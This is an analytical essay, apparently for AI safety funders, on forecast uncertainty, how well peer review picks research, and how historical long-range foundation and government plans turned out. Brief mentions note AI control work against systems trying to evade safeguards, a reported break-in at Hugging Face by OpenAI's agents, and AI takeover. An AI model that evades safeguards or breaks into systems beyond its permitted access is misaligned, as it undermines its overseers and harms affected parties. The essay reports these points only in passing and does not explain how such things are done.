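### How far to widen it

The evidence for widening forecasts is stronger than the evidence for shifting them. Biological anchors put the median wait from 2020 at about 30 years, and current forecasts suggest the true wait may be closer to ten. Kokotajlo's forecast wait for expert-level AI was about three years in April 2025, five in January 2026 and probably less than two by November. Errors and revisions by a factor of around three seem to be normal, even for people who study the subject full-time.

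A reasonable rule of thumb is that an 80% interval should run from a third of the median wait to three times the median wait. This comes from only a few cases, and a funder could defend a somewhat wider interval. The table shows what the rule implies for grants that take five or ten years to pay off. (It uses lognormal curves, like the invented forecast with a median of ten years, which is slightly wider.)

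| Median wait | 80% interval | Chance AI takes over 5 years | Chance it takes over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 months to 6 years | 14% | 3% |
| 4 years | 16 months to 12 years | 40% | 14% |
| 10 years | 3 years 4 months to 30 years | 79% | 50% |

Widening the forecast interval matters most for a funder who expects AI very soon. With a two-year median and an interval from half to twice that, there would be less than a 5% chance that AI takes more than five years to arrive. The wider interval triples that chance to 14%. Even at 14%, a grant that only has an effect after five years would have to look about seven times as good as one that has an effect immediately. With a four-year median, the same widening raises the chance only from 34% to 40%, so the median matters more than the spread.

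Nobody has shown whose median is right, so a funder should combine several. Combined forecasts beat most individuals in both the tournament and the 25-year study, and in the 25-year study the gain was largest for the longest forecasts. Giving the three rows equal weight yields a 44% chance that AI takes more than five years to arrive and a 22% chance that it takes more than ten. A funder with better reasons to trust people who expect AI soon can change the weights. But it would need to be very sure of those weights to stop funding five-year projects altogether, or to fund little else.

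Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead made a similar correction in August. His model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. News three months later supported the model's earlier dates. Caution about a model can therefore also make a forecast less accurate, though this does not mean the correction was a mistake, since the news could have gone the other way.

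The less-than-4% result is also a reason to prefer broader models. If a broader model had given the same speed-up a 20% chance, the result should raise a funder's odds on the broader model over the narrow one at least fivefold.

### Questions that would settle more

A funder can learn more from forecasts by choosing questions on which people with different timelines disagree. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A yes would multiply the odds favoring the experts' view over the superforecasters' by nine, but a no, which both groups expect, would barely change those odds.

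Funders learn more from questions on which the two sides expect different answers. Suppose people with short timelines give an 80% chance that METR will estimate at least a threefold speed-up from AI by the end of 2027, and people with long timelines give it 20%. Once the answer was known, a funder that had trusted both groups equally would have 80% confidence in the group whose forecast was closer. These numbers are invented, but a funder could collect real ones in an afternoon by asking a dozen forecasters.

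The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Funders could use the same method for AI timelines, where forecasters disagree less and answers come sooner.

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's date falls in late 2027, so his forecast can be checked soon. If AI could do only half of those jobs by then, that would be moderate evidence for a longer timeline. It would be weaker evidence for Erdil's date in particular, because Cotra's forecast would fit that result equally well.

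Forecasting questions need precise wording, or the answers will be as hard to judge as the 1964 forecast about high-IQ machines. People could disagree about whether "AI could do 99% of remote jobs" has come true, because it doesn't specify cost, reliability or who decides. A funder should name a judge, set the date and say what evidence the judge will use. It should also record a simple trend forecast beforehand, so that it can later check whether the experts improved on it.

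Better measurements would also help. The model that reached about 12 hours on METR's test had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks and often relied on guesses about how long people would take to do them. That interval is too wide to distinguish between a forecast of expert-level AI in 2028 and one in 2035. A grant to write several dozen new tasks, each taking a skilled person a week or more, and to pay people to complete them would narrow the interval within a year.

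## Whether experts and grantmakers can pick the research that will matter

Even if everyone agreed that advanced AI would arrive in 2034, a funder with $2 million would still have to choose among dozens of proposals, and could easily pick research that turns out to be useless. If experts can recognise useful work in advance, the funder should pay them to review the proposals, then fund the ones they choose. Otherwise, it should spread the money widely and spend little on review.

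AI safety is too young a field to show whether experts and grantmakers can pick the research that will matter. Medical research is a better place to start, because it has decades of reviewers' scores to compare with what each grant produced.

### What reviewers' scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is best. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 130,000 grants from 1980 to 2008 that controlled for each applicant's field and past publications. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

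In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

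These results are compatible. In the second analysis, a score ten points better went with about 96 more citations on average, compared with a median of 128 per grant. Part of that difference is probably an artefact, because recent grants needed better scores to win and recent papers collect more citations. Citations also vary so much between grants that the score is a poor predictor for any one of them. A funder making a thousand grants therefore gains a fair amount from good reviewers, but a funder making five may not notice the difference. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither shows whether panels were right about the applications they rejected.

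Citations are also a poor measure of what a safety funder wants. They measure attention from other researchers, which tends to go to people who are already well known. A popular mistake could be cited often. An unpublished safety method would get no citations even if a company adopted it, and the cybersecurity test Cybench is useful regardless of how many academics cite it.

### How far reviewers agree

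In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

Discussion brings the reviewers on a panel into agreement, but a different panel would reach a different consensus. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A funder should therefore give little weight to its advisers all agreeing by the end of a meeting.

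The largest recent study covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found that differences between applications accounted for only 18–29% of the variation in single reviewers' scores. This share is the reliability of one review, *r*. Averaging *k* independent reviews raises it to

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

By this formula, the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good. Few funders can afford that many, and most don't need them. The table assumes *r* = 0.25. The last column compares the benefit over random selection of choosing by average score with the benefit of choosing by the average view of unlimited reviewers. This comparison assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped.

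| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 87% |

Going from one reviewer to three helps more than going from three to nine. Three reviewers are sensible for most grants, and more for very large ones. But the calculation behind this assumes the reviewers' average view is correct, so it counts a mistake they all make as a success.

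Hesselberg and colleagues also found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received harder applications. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adjusting for them would help very little.

Reviewers agree more about which applications to reject than about which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of this gap arises because the pass mark was high and most applications fell well short of it. Reviewers' scores differed more for the poorer applications, but they usually agreed that these were below the pass mark.

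### Choosing partly by lottery

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder could have them screen out the weak ones and then choose among the rest by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand started doing this in 2013 for early-stage research. Its panel reads short anonymous applications and judges only whether each is viable and might transform its field. A lottery then picks among those that pass. The Volkswagen Foundation has tried a version in which reviewers first choose a few outstanding proposals to fund. Gigerenzer and colleagues prefer that version because it guarantees money for the proposals that everyone rates highest.

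The British Academy has used a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass its quality check, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The number of applicants has risen by about 70%, which must use up some of the time that assessors save. A German funder ran the lottery before the review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this cut the total cost of choosing grants by 68%, but an excellent proposal can lose before anyone reads it.

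None of this shows that lotteries choose research as good as panels do. The British Academy says it needs more time to learn how its projects turn out, and the NIH scores did carry some information, which a lottery would ignore. Losing that information matters more for larger grants. If three experts each spend five hours on an application at $150 an hour, the review costs $2,250, which is 23% of a $10,000 grant but less than 0.05% of a $5 million one. A lottery among decent applications makes sense for the small grant but would be reckless for the large one.

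Lotteries can also test how well grantmakers choose. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 researchers from the New Zealand scheme for an average of 3.8 years and compared winners with losers. The winners were chosen by lottery, so the comparison is fair, but 88 people are too few to detect anything but a large effect. An AI safety funder could run a similar test on its own staff by funding a random fifth of the applications just below its funding cutoff. Later, it could ask outsiders to compare these projects with those just above the cutoff, without telling them which are which.

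### Funders' forecasts about their own grants

Open Philanthropy's staff often put forecasts in their grant write-ups, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them as true or false (Prieto, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, 2022).

The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. A forecaster who picks the right side of each question 68% of the time and always claims 68% confidence would score about the same. Calibration was good except for forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though staff had scored just eight of those.

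Prieto's figures also show where the accuracy was lacking. A Brier score is roughly the calibration error, plus 0.25 when half the events happen, minus the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't:

$$0.217\approx 0.004+0.250-0.037$$

Staff achieved about 15% of the maximum possible resolution of 0.25. They judged their own uncertainty well but could say little about which grants would meet their goals. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. More effort might have improved them, but Prieto was unsure it would be worth the time.

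Only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones, but staff chose what to forecast and may have avoided the hardest long-range questions. The forecasts' subjects are a bigger limitation, because a funder could predict them all correctly and still pay for research that never reduces any risk. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee will hire analysts, whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant, and whether a trusted expert will call the work "very good" after two years.

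GiveWell also checked its forecasts in *Making Predictions about Our Grants*, when 198 of 660 had results. Its researchers were slightly too confident about likely events, and both they and their grantees were often too optimistic about how long things would take. Delays matter more if advanced AI is close. If its chance of arriving is constant from year to year, a six-month delay reduces a project's expected value by about 3% when the median wait is ten years, and by 16% when it is two.

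### The record in AI safety

In its 2025 appeal for new donors, Coefficient Giving lists its successes from ten years of grants. Besides Cybench, it names Epoch AI, whose data on AI progress the British government has cited, and Redwood Research, which developed ways to keep AI systems safe even if the systems try to get around their safeguards. It also names BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

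In 2019, MATS was a side project of some Stanford students. Its first grant was $250,000, and its first group had five fellows. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, writes that MATS now takes around 100 fellows at a time, several times a year, and that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. He adds that many of the most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". This is a good argument for making small early grants, but a weaker one for Coefficient's ability to pick winners, since a funder that had foreseen the result would presumably have offered more than $250,000.

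Nearly everything on the list also measures activity. Training thousands of people, or creating a test that governments use, probably helps, but nobody has measured how much either lowers the risk of a catastrophe. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people who are that able and motivated might have entered the field anyway. Comparing applicants it barely accepted with those it narrowly rejected would better show what the programme adds.

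A funder that grades its own grants has several ways to fool itself. It chooses which grants to mention, and Coefficient's appeal has no matching list of failures. The people who approved a grant often decide what counts as success, as they did for most of the forecasts that Prieto studied. A large funder can even produce the evidence. If it pays for many of the jobs in a field, its training programmes will seem to place people well. (MATS has a partial answer to this, because AI companies and governments have hired many of its alumni.)

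Outside evaluations are rare. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) judged 23 small grants, worth $803,650 in total, from a fund that supports AI safety and related work. At least two years after the fund made the grants, eleven had done at least as well as he had expected, six had fallen short, and he could find very little about the other six. The success rate was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on what those six achieved. One clear success was a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's AI safety videos, whose average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000.

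Sempere mostly relied on quick internet searches, left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and warned that his judgments were speculative. Still, he found that people who had already done similar work did much better, a pattern grantmakers can use. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had done such a review before.

A better evaluation would be cheap. Coefficient's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million. If three outsiders each spent ten hours on each of 40 randomly chosen grants, the work would take 1,200 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $180,000, or about 0.1% of the money granted.

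### When models change which research works

Coefficient gave only $46 million to technical safety in 2024. Berger says the team saw in early 2025 that better models had made safety experiments more practical. Researchers now had promising directions and mainly lacked money and people. A grantmaker who dismissed such experiments in 2018 because the models were too weak might have been right then and wrong by 2025.

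The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, has moved away from mathematical theory. It was once best known for this work, but it came to doubt that alignment research could succeed in time and now concentrates on policy, including its draft treaty. This shift does not show that the theory was wrong, since it may have needed more years than the institute expected to have.

In both cases, a judgment about research depended on a forecast of AI progress. Berger says people with short timelines have predicted recent progress much better than he did. Anyone choosing research for 2034 has to guess what models will be like by then, even if the date is certain. Funders can reduce this problem by asking applicants which features of today's models their work relies on, and checking before each renewal whether newer models still have them.

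### Being mostly wrong and still doing well

Some funders practice hits-based giving, in which they expect most of their grants to fail and hope that a few large successes will make up for them. Suppose one grant in twenty does 100 units of good and each of the others does 1. Twenty grants then do 119 units on average, with 84% coming from the one hit. A cautious funder whose twenty grants each do 3 units does 60 in total. The first funder does about twice as much good, even though 95% of its grants fail.

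A funder with a 5% hit rate has a 36% chance of getting no hits from twenty grants, in which case it produces only 20 units of value. It takes a long time for a funder's record to become good evidence of its skill. Distinguishing a 10% hit rate from a 5% one takes about 180 grants, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. A donor who makes ten grants a year would need 18 years, plus the time it takes for hits to become obvious. Coefficient's technical team makes enough grants in a year, but still has to wait for the results.

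Sempere notes that a modest success rate may mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk, but poor choices could produce the same rate. Funders can therefore easily use hits-based giving as an excuse for poor choices.

Even rough judgment is valuable when hits are this important. A panel that rejects half of all proposals but keeps 80% of the hits raises the average value of a grant by half. If it keeps only 30% of the hits, because the best ideas look strange at first, it lowers the average by a third, and the funder would do better to choose at random. Funders should therefore examine what their panels turn down, which they can easily start by listing rejected applicants who later did well with other funding.

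### Ways of combining judgments

Different ways of choosing grants lead to different mistakes. In the invented example below, each judge has a 20% chance of seeing the value of a good but unusual project, and a 10% chance of liking a bad one. The table shows how likely each project is to get money if the judges decide independently. Regrantors are people who get a budget from a funder to spend as they like.

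| Project | One programme officer | Majority of a panel of five | Any one of ten regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good but unusual | 20% | 6% | 89% |
| Bad | 10% | 1% | 65% |

The panel is very good at stopping bad projects but very bad at funding unusual ones. Regrantors readily fund unusual projects but also let bad ones through. If a bad project would only waste $50,000, regranting is well worth it for the chance of funding a big success. If it could do real harm, for example by making AI more capable or turning politicians against safety rules, the funder should require wider agreement or at least give someone a veto.

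A single programme officer falls in between on both counts. One officer can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible for the decision. A full-time officer can also follow a grantee for years. EA Funds is hiring a full-time team for its new Transformative AI Fund. But nobody corrects a single officer's blind spots, so a second person should review the larger grants and some of the rejections.

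Panels work better if members vote before they talk. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes using both independent votes and discussion. Early votes give the funder a record of who disagreed, which the final consensus alone would not.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to keep the benefits of a panel without letting averages hide an adviser's enthusiasm for an applicant. In its simulation process, each adviser estimates how much good every applicant would do with its first dollars and with further money. Software uses these estimates to work out how each adviser would spend a given budget, and the donors decide how much weight to give each adviser. The advisers can discuss the applicants and revise their estimates during the process.

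Suppose three advisers rate one project 10, 1 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. A panel that averages the scores prefers the second project. If each adviser instead controls a third of the money, the first project also gets funded. Dividing the money this way suits a funder looking for a few big successes, but it lets overconfident advisers fund weak projects, so donors have to judge whose enthusiasm to trust.

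Open calls address a different error, in which funders never hear about a good project. They help most with people outside the usual social circles, and Coefficient used one for its large expansion in 2025. They mainly take up applicants' time. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports a record 325 proposals in a year when the fund gave out €2.4 million. If each took 20 hours to write, the total would be 6,500 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. A one-page first round would avoid much of this work.

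### Mistakes that everyone shares

All these methods work less well if the judges think alike. Suppose the judges in the example share one opinion on half of all projects. The chance that at least one of the ten regrantors funds the unusual project then drops from 89% to 55%, and the panel's chance of funding the bad one rises from 1% to 5%. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help the panel.

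AI safety is especially prone to this because it is small and has few funders. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows to help Coefficient investigate grants, including by interviewing outside experts. MATS, which trains these fellows, is itself a Coefficient grantee, and many of those experts probably depend on Coefficient's money too. Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan. None of this is improper, and people who know the subject well will usually know each other. But an expert who thinks a popular research agenda is worthless has reasons to keep quiet if its funder also pays their salary.

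Regranting and the simulation process can't fix this if every adviser comes from the same circle. A funder should also privately consult some people who don't need its money, such as security engineers, academics in neighbouring fields and researchers with secure jobs. They will know less about AI safety and will sometimes miss the point of a proposal, but paying five of them $200 an hour to spend an eight-hour day each on a $5 million proposal would cost only $8,000.

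## How long-range plans by foundations and governments have turned out

A funder may waste money on an excellent ten-year programme if the future it was designed for never comes. Foundations and governments have taken this risk many times. To judge the results, it is better to start with whole series of official forecasts that someone has later checked than with stories about famous grants, which are a poor guide because people choose which ones to tell.

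### American energy projections

Every year, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects the country's energy use and prices, and it regularly compares its old projections with what happened. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers projections going back to 1994. The table shows the typical spread of the errors (one standard deviation) by how far ahead the projections looked. For prices, the spread is a factor, so 2 means that prices of double or half the projection were common.

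| | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 2% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Electricity sales | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Coal use | 5% | 21% | 41% | 62% |
| Price of imported oil | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Price of gas for power plants | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Total energy use is fairly easy to project because people keep their cars, appliances and factory equipment for years. Coal use is much harder to project because power companies can switch to another fuel. Price projections seem to get more accurate beyond ten years out, but this is probably because few of those projections are old enough to check.

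The spread also leaves out any error that the projections share. Projections made since 2007 missed actual solar generation by 46% on average, and four in five were too low, even though the spread for solar power was only 6% at ten years. One reason is that EIA assumes current laws won't change, so it projected that solar tax credits would expire on schedule, but Congress kept extending them. A funder can correct a steady bias like this once somebody has measured it, as long as the cause persists.

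EIA also publishes high and low cases, but the range between them was sometimes too narrow. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), gas production in some years exceeded even the case that assumed plentiful supply and fast technical progress. Coal use fell faster than in most of the alternative cases. A funder that tests its plan against several futures could make the same mistake by choosing futures that are too similar.

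On this evidence, a long-range plan is safer when it depends on a broad total than on which technology supplies that total. Cotra's biological anchors report fits this pattern, since its forecasts were good for data-centre spending and poor for algorithms.

### Japan's technology surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) also reports about 70% for 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys.

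Most of the successes were partial, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
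| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The reviewers were generous in grading forecasts as partial successes. In 2009 they gave that grade to one forecast that human efforts would help balance the Earth's heat budget and another that AI would mimic the brain's thought processes.

The fall in full success from 28% to 10% may reflect changes in the questions rather than worse forecasting by the experts. About 24% of the topics in the 1971 survey were short-range, compared with less than 2% in the 1992 survey. Later surveys also had more questions about whether a technology would come into wide use, which is harder to judge.

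For a funder with a deadline, the main weakness is that the reviewers didn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. Yokoo's examples include large errors in both directions. In 1997, just before Dolly the sheep was announced, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. In 1977 they expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. Experts kept postponing that date in later surveys, and in the ninth they forecast that a suitable drug would be developed in 2023.

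The direction of the error depended partly on the field. Of the 46 life-science topics that the 1992 survey placed after 2010, 29 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. Experts in this fast-moving science were too cautious, as many AI forecasters were later. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came true early.

Even a correct forecast of a need can lead a funder to the wrong technology. The reviewers cited a rival technology as a reason for failure in about 30% of the failed topics from the fourth and fifth surveys, or roughly a tenth of all the topics in those surveys. For example, experts expected ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet connected them instead. Money spent on training network engineers would have kept most of its value, unlike money spent on ISDN equipment.

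*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) gives a more favourable verdict on forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, calling their accuracy "respectably high", though it was published two years before the target date. Together, these reviews suggest that experts are fairly good at naming the technologies that will matter, but give little reason to trust the dates they predict.

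### Carnegie and the Soviet arsenal

A forecast is only part of a plan, and a funder can sometimes do well even after the forecast turns out to be wrong. In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, began a programme to prevent nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Carnegie's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012), the programme paid for research on arms control and for contacts between American and Soviet experts. By 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the urgent danger was that its government would lose control of its weapons.

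The people Carnegie had supported could work on the new problem. A Harvard team led by Ashton Carter studied how the Soviet Union might lose control of the weapons, with money from Carnegie and the MacArthur Foundation. In November 1991, according to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had to withdraw a proposal to help Moscow secure its weapons because it had too little support. Six days later Carnegie's president brought Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed to help their staff draft a new bill. The Senate passed it 86 to 8, and the US president signed it 23 days after the briefing.

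The Nunn-Lugar Act authorised $400 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation. By 2009 the programme it created had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 32 nuclear submarines.

Carnegie had not foreseen any of this in 1983. Its funding succeeded because it had built up a group of experts on the subject who had met the right senators, and because it redirected them when the danger changed.

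The foundations can't take all the credit, though. Nunn was working on the problem before he saw the Harvard study, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis thinks a similar law might have passed without the study, but almost certainly later. If so, the foundations helped the law pass sooner, at a dangerous time. That may have been worth a great deal, but much less than the whole programme.

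The cost is uncertain too, because Soskis didn't establish how much Carnegie and MacArthur spent on the field in total. He does record that in 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a think tank, a $5 million grant that paid for much of the research. Dividing the $400 million by that grant gives a ratio of 80 to 1, but this ignores a decade of other grants and assumes that Congress would otherwise have done nothing.

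### MacArthur's plan for 2030

In December 2015 MacArthur's board endorsed a nuclear plan with much clearer goals than Carnegie's. The foundation wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025. It also wanted countries to negotiate an agreement by 2030 to stop producing weapons-usable material and eliminate their stocks. The MacArthur Foundation reports that it made 228 grants for this work, worth $100.8 million, between October 2014 and June 2020.

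The MacArthur Foundation's plan assumed that progress under President Obama would continue. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, MacArthur moved more of the money into protecting existing agreements. But in *Nuclear Challenges*, an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) found that the foundation did not significantly change its approaches or expected results.

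Gienapp and colleagues credit the grantees with helping to close a plutonium plant in South Carolina and to develop workable options for Japan's surplus plutonium. The grantees also kept diplomatic contacts open while several treaties collapsed or came under strain. But the treaty system was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, and the evaluation found no "clear line of sight" to the plan's later goals.

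MacArthur then spent roughly $30 million over three years winding down its nuclear programme, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* puts the final total at $130.2 million, given to 94 organisations. Evaluators of the last phase told the foundation that it had ended the programme "at a sensitive moment", with nuclear risks rising.

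The plan was failing by its own goals when MacArthur ended it. The grants may still have slowed the damage, but nobody can observe how weak the treaties would have been without that funding.

Carnegie and MacArthur probably got different results partly because Carnegie changed its aim while MacArthur mostly changed its budget. But they also faced different surprises. The collapse of the Soviet Union made officials in both countries eager for outside advice, while Trump's election left MacArthur's grantees with fewer officials who wanted to hear from them. MacArthur might have failed even with a more flexible plan.

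### The forecast that many countries would get the bomb

Governments sometimes act on a forecast to prevent what it predicts. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow as the cost fell. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The United States and the Soviet Union also expected many new nuclear powers. Serious negotiations began in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

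Of the eight countries, only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa later built a few bombs and gave them up, and the other four never built any.

Two out of eight is a poor score, but the forecast may have been very useful if it helped produce the treaty. *The NPT Learning from a Longtermist Success* considers the treaty the best example of countries cooperating on a hard problem, and points out that only North Korea has withdrawn. However, some countries on the list had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany, for instance, had American protection.

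The commitment was mainly diplomatic, so there is no single budget to compare with the result. The work is also ongoing, because inspectors have to keep checking and governments have to keep supporting the treaty. At the 2026 review conference, its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, sees this as a sign of deeper strain but not of collapse.

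### A computer project and a 200-year trust

Japan's Fifth Generation project depended on a much narrower forecast, that advanced AI would need special parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. The government spent more than 50 billion yen on the project from 1982 to 1992. The researchers built working prototypes, but ordinary computers improved so fast that few customers wanted the special ones. AI research also moved towards systems that learn from data. The project's most lasting result was probably the computer scientists it trained.

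When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia under a 200-year plan. The cities were to lend the money to young craftsmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Most of that would then go to public works, and he expected the rest to grow to about £4 million in the second century.

Franklin's arithmetic was correct, but factories replaced many of the small workshops, and demand for the loans fell. By 1990 Boston had roughly $5 million and Philadelphia roughly $2 million, less than he had projected even before allowing for inflation. The gap between the two cities also shows how much depends on the people who run a fund. As times changed, the managers found other uses for the money, and Boston used some of it to start a technical college that still exists. For patient philanthropy, the case is mildly encouraging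 about whether a trust can survive, but much less so about its returns.

### What lasted when the forecast was wrong

People and institutions kept their value better than work that depended on a single technology. Carnegie's experts, the Fifth Generation researchers and Boston's college all remained useful after the original plans were out of date, but the Fifth Generation machines did not.

This is a reason to favour general skills when a forecast is doubtful, but not a very strong one. Trained people will nearly always do something afterwards, so a funder can nearly always find a success to point to. As with MATS's alumni, those people might have done as much without the training. Institutions also need income as well as useful skills. Several organisations that MacArthur had supported worried about their finances as it withdrew, although many made progress on the problem before the programme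 ended.

The cases also support changing a plan's purpose when circumstances change, as Carnegie and the managers of Franklin's trusts did. Knowing when to do this is harder. A funder that changes its purpose too readily may abandon good long-term work after one bad year.

### How the record misleads

Historians and foundations write more about successes than failures. Suppose 20 of 200 long-range programmes succeed, and half of the successes get a written history but only one in twenty of the failures does. The record will then contain 10 successes and 9 failures, so a true success rate of 10% will look like 53%.

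Several funders can also claim the same success. Carnegie's history of its nuclear work describes the research behind the Nunn-Lugar Act without mentioning MacArthur, while MacArthur says that studies it supported helped win the votes. Both claims may be fair, but anyone who adds up the achievements in foundations' histories will count this law twice. Soskis found participants' accounts especially useful, but participants had reasons to remember their own role as important.

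Vague goals make a programme look better in hindsight. Carnegie set out to avoid a war between two superpowers, and people now praise the programme for helping to secure a collapsing country's weapons. MacArthur named two results and two dates, so everyone can see it was missing them. Comparing the two will therefore make MacArthur look worse for having been more open about its goals.

Opportunity cost is the hardest cost to see. A programme can meet all its goals and still be a poor choice if the money would have done more elsewhere. MacArthur might have achieved more by spending its $130.2 million on preventing pandemics, or it might have achieved nothing.

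### What is different about AI safety

AI safety funders may have much less time than Carnegie, whose programme ran for eight years before the Nunn-Lugar Act. Under the earlier rule of thumb for widening forecasts, a ten-year median gives a 60% chance that AI takes longer than eight years to arrive. The chance falls to 21% with a four-year median and 5% with a two-year median. A funder that expects AI soon can't build a field slowly, as Carnegie did, but it can support experts who already know the subject and introduce them to officials now.

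AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. A nuclear expert trained in 1983 still knew a lot about Soviet weapons in 1991, while a researcher who spent eight years on one AI design might find that companies had stopped using it. General skills should therefore be worth even more in AI safety than in the historical cases, though they may go out of date sooner.

Many of the past successes also came after an earlier failure. Nunn's first proposal collapsed, and he got another chance within a week. If each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. A historical success rate from problems that allowed three attempts would be more than double the rate for a problem that allowed only one. This difference matters most for measures meant to stop an AI takeover, which may have to work the first time. Most AI safety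 grants fund work that can be repeated. For example, a training course or a campaign for a new law that fails in 2027 can be tried again in 2028.

### Better evidence

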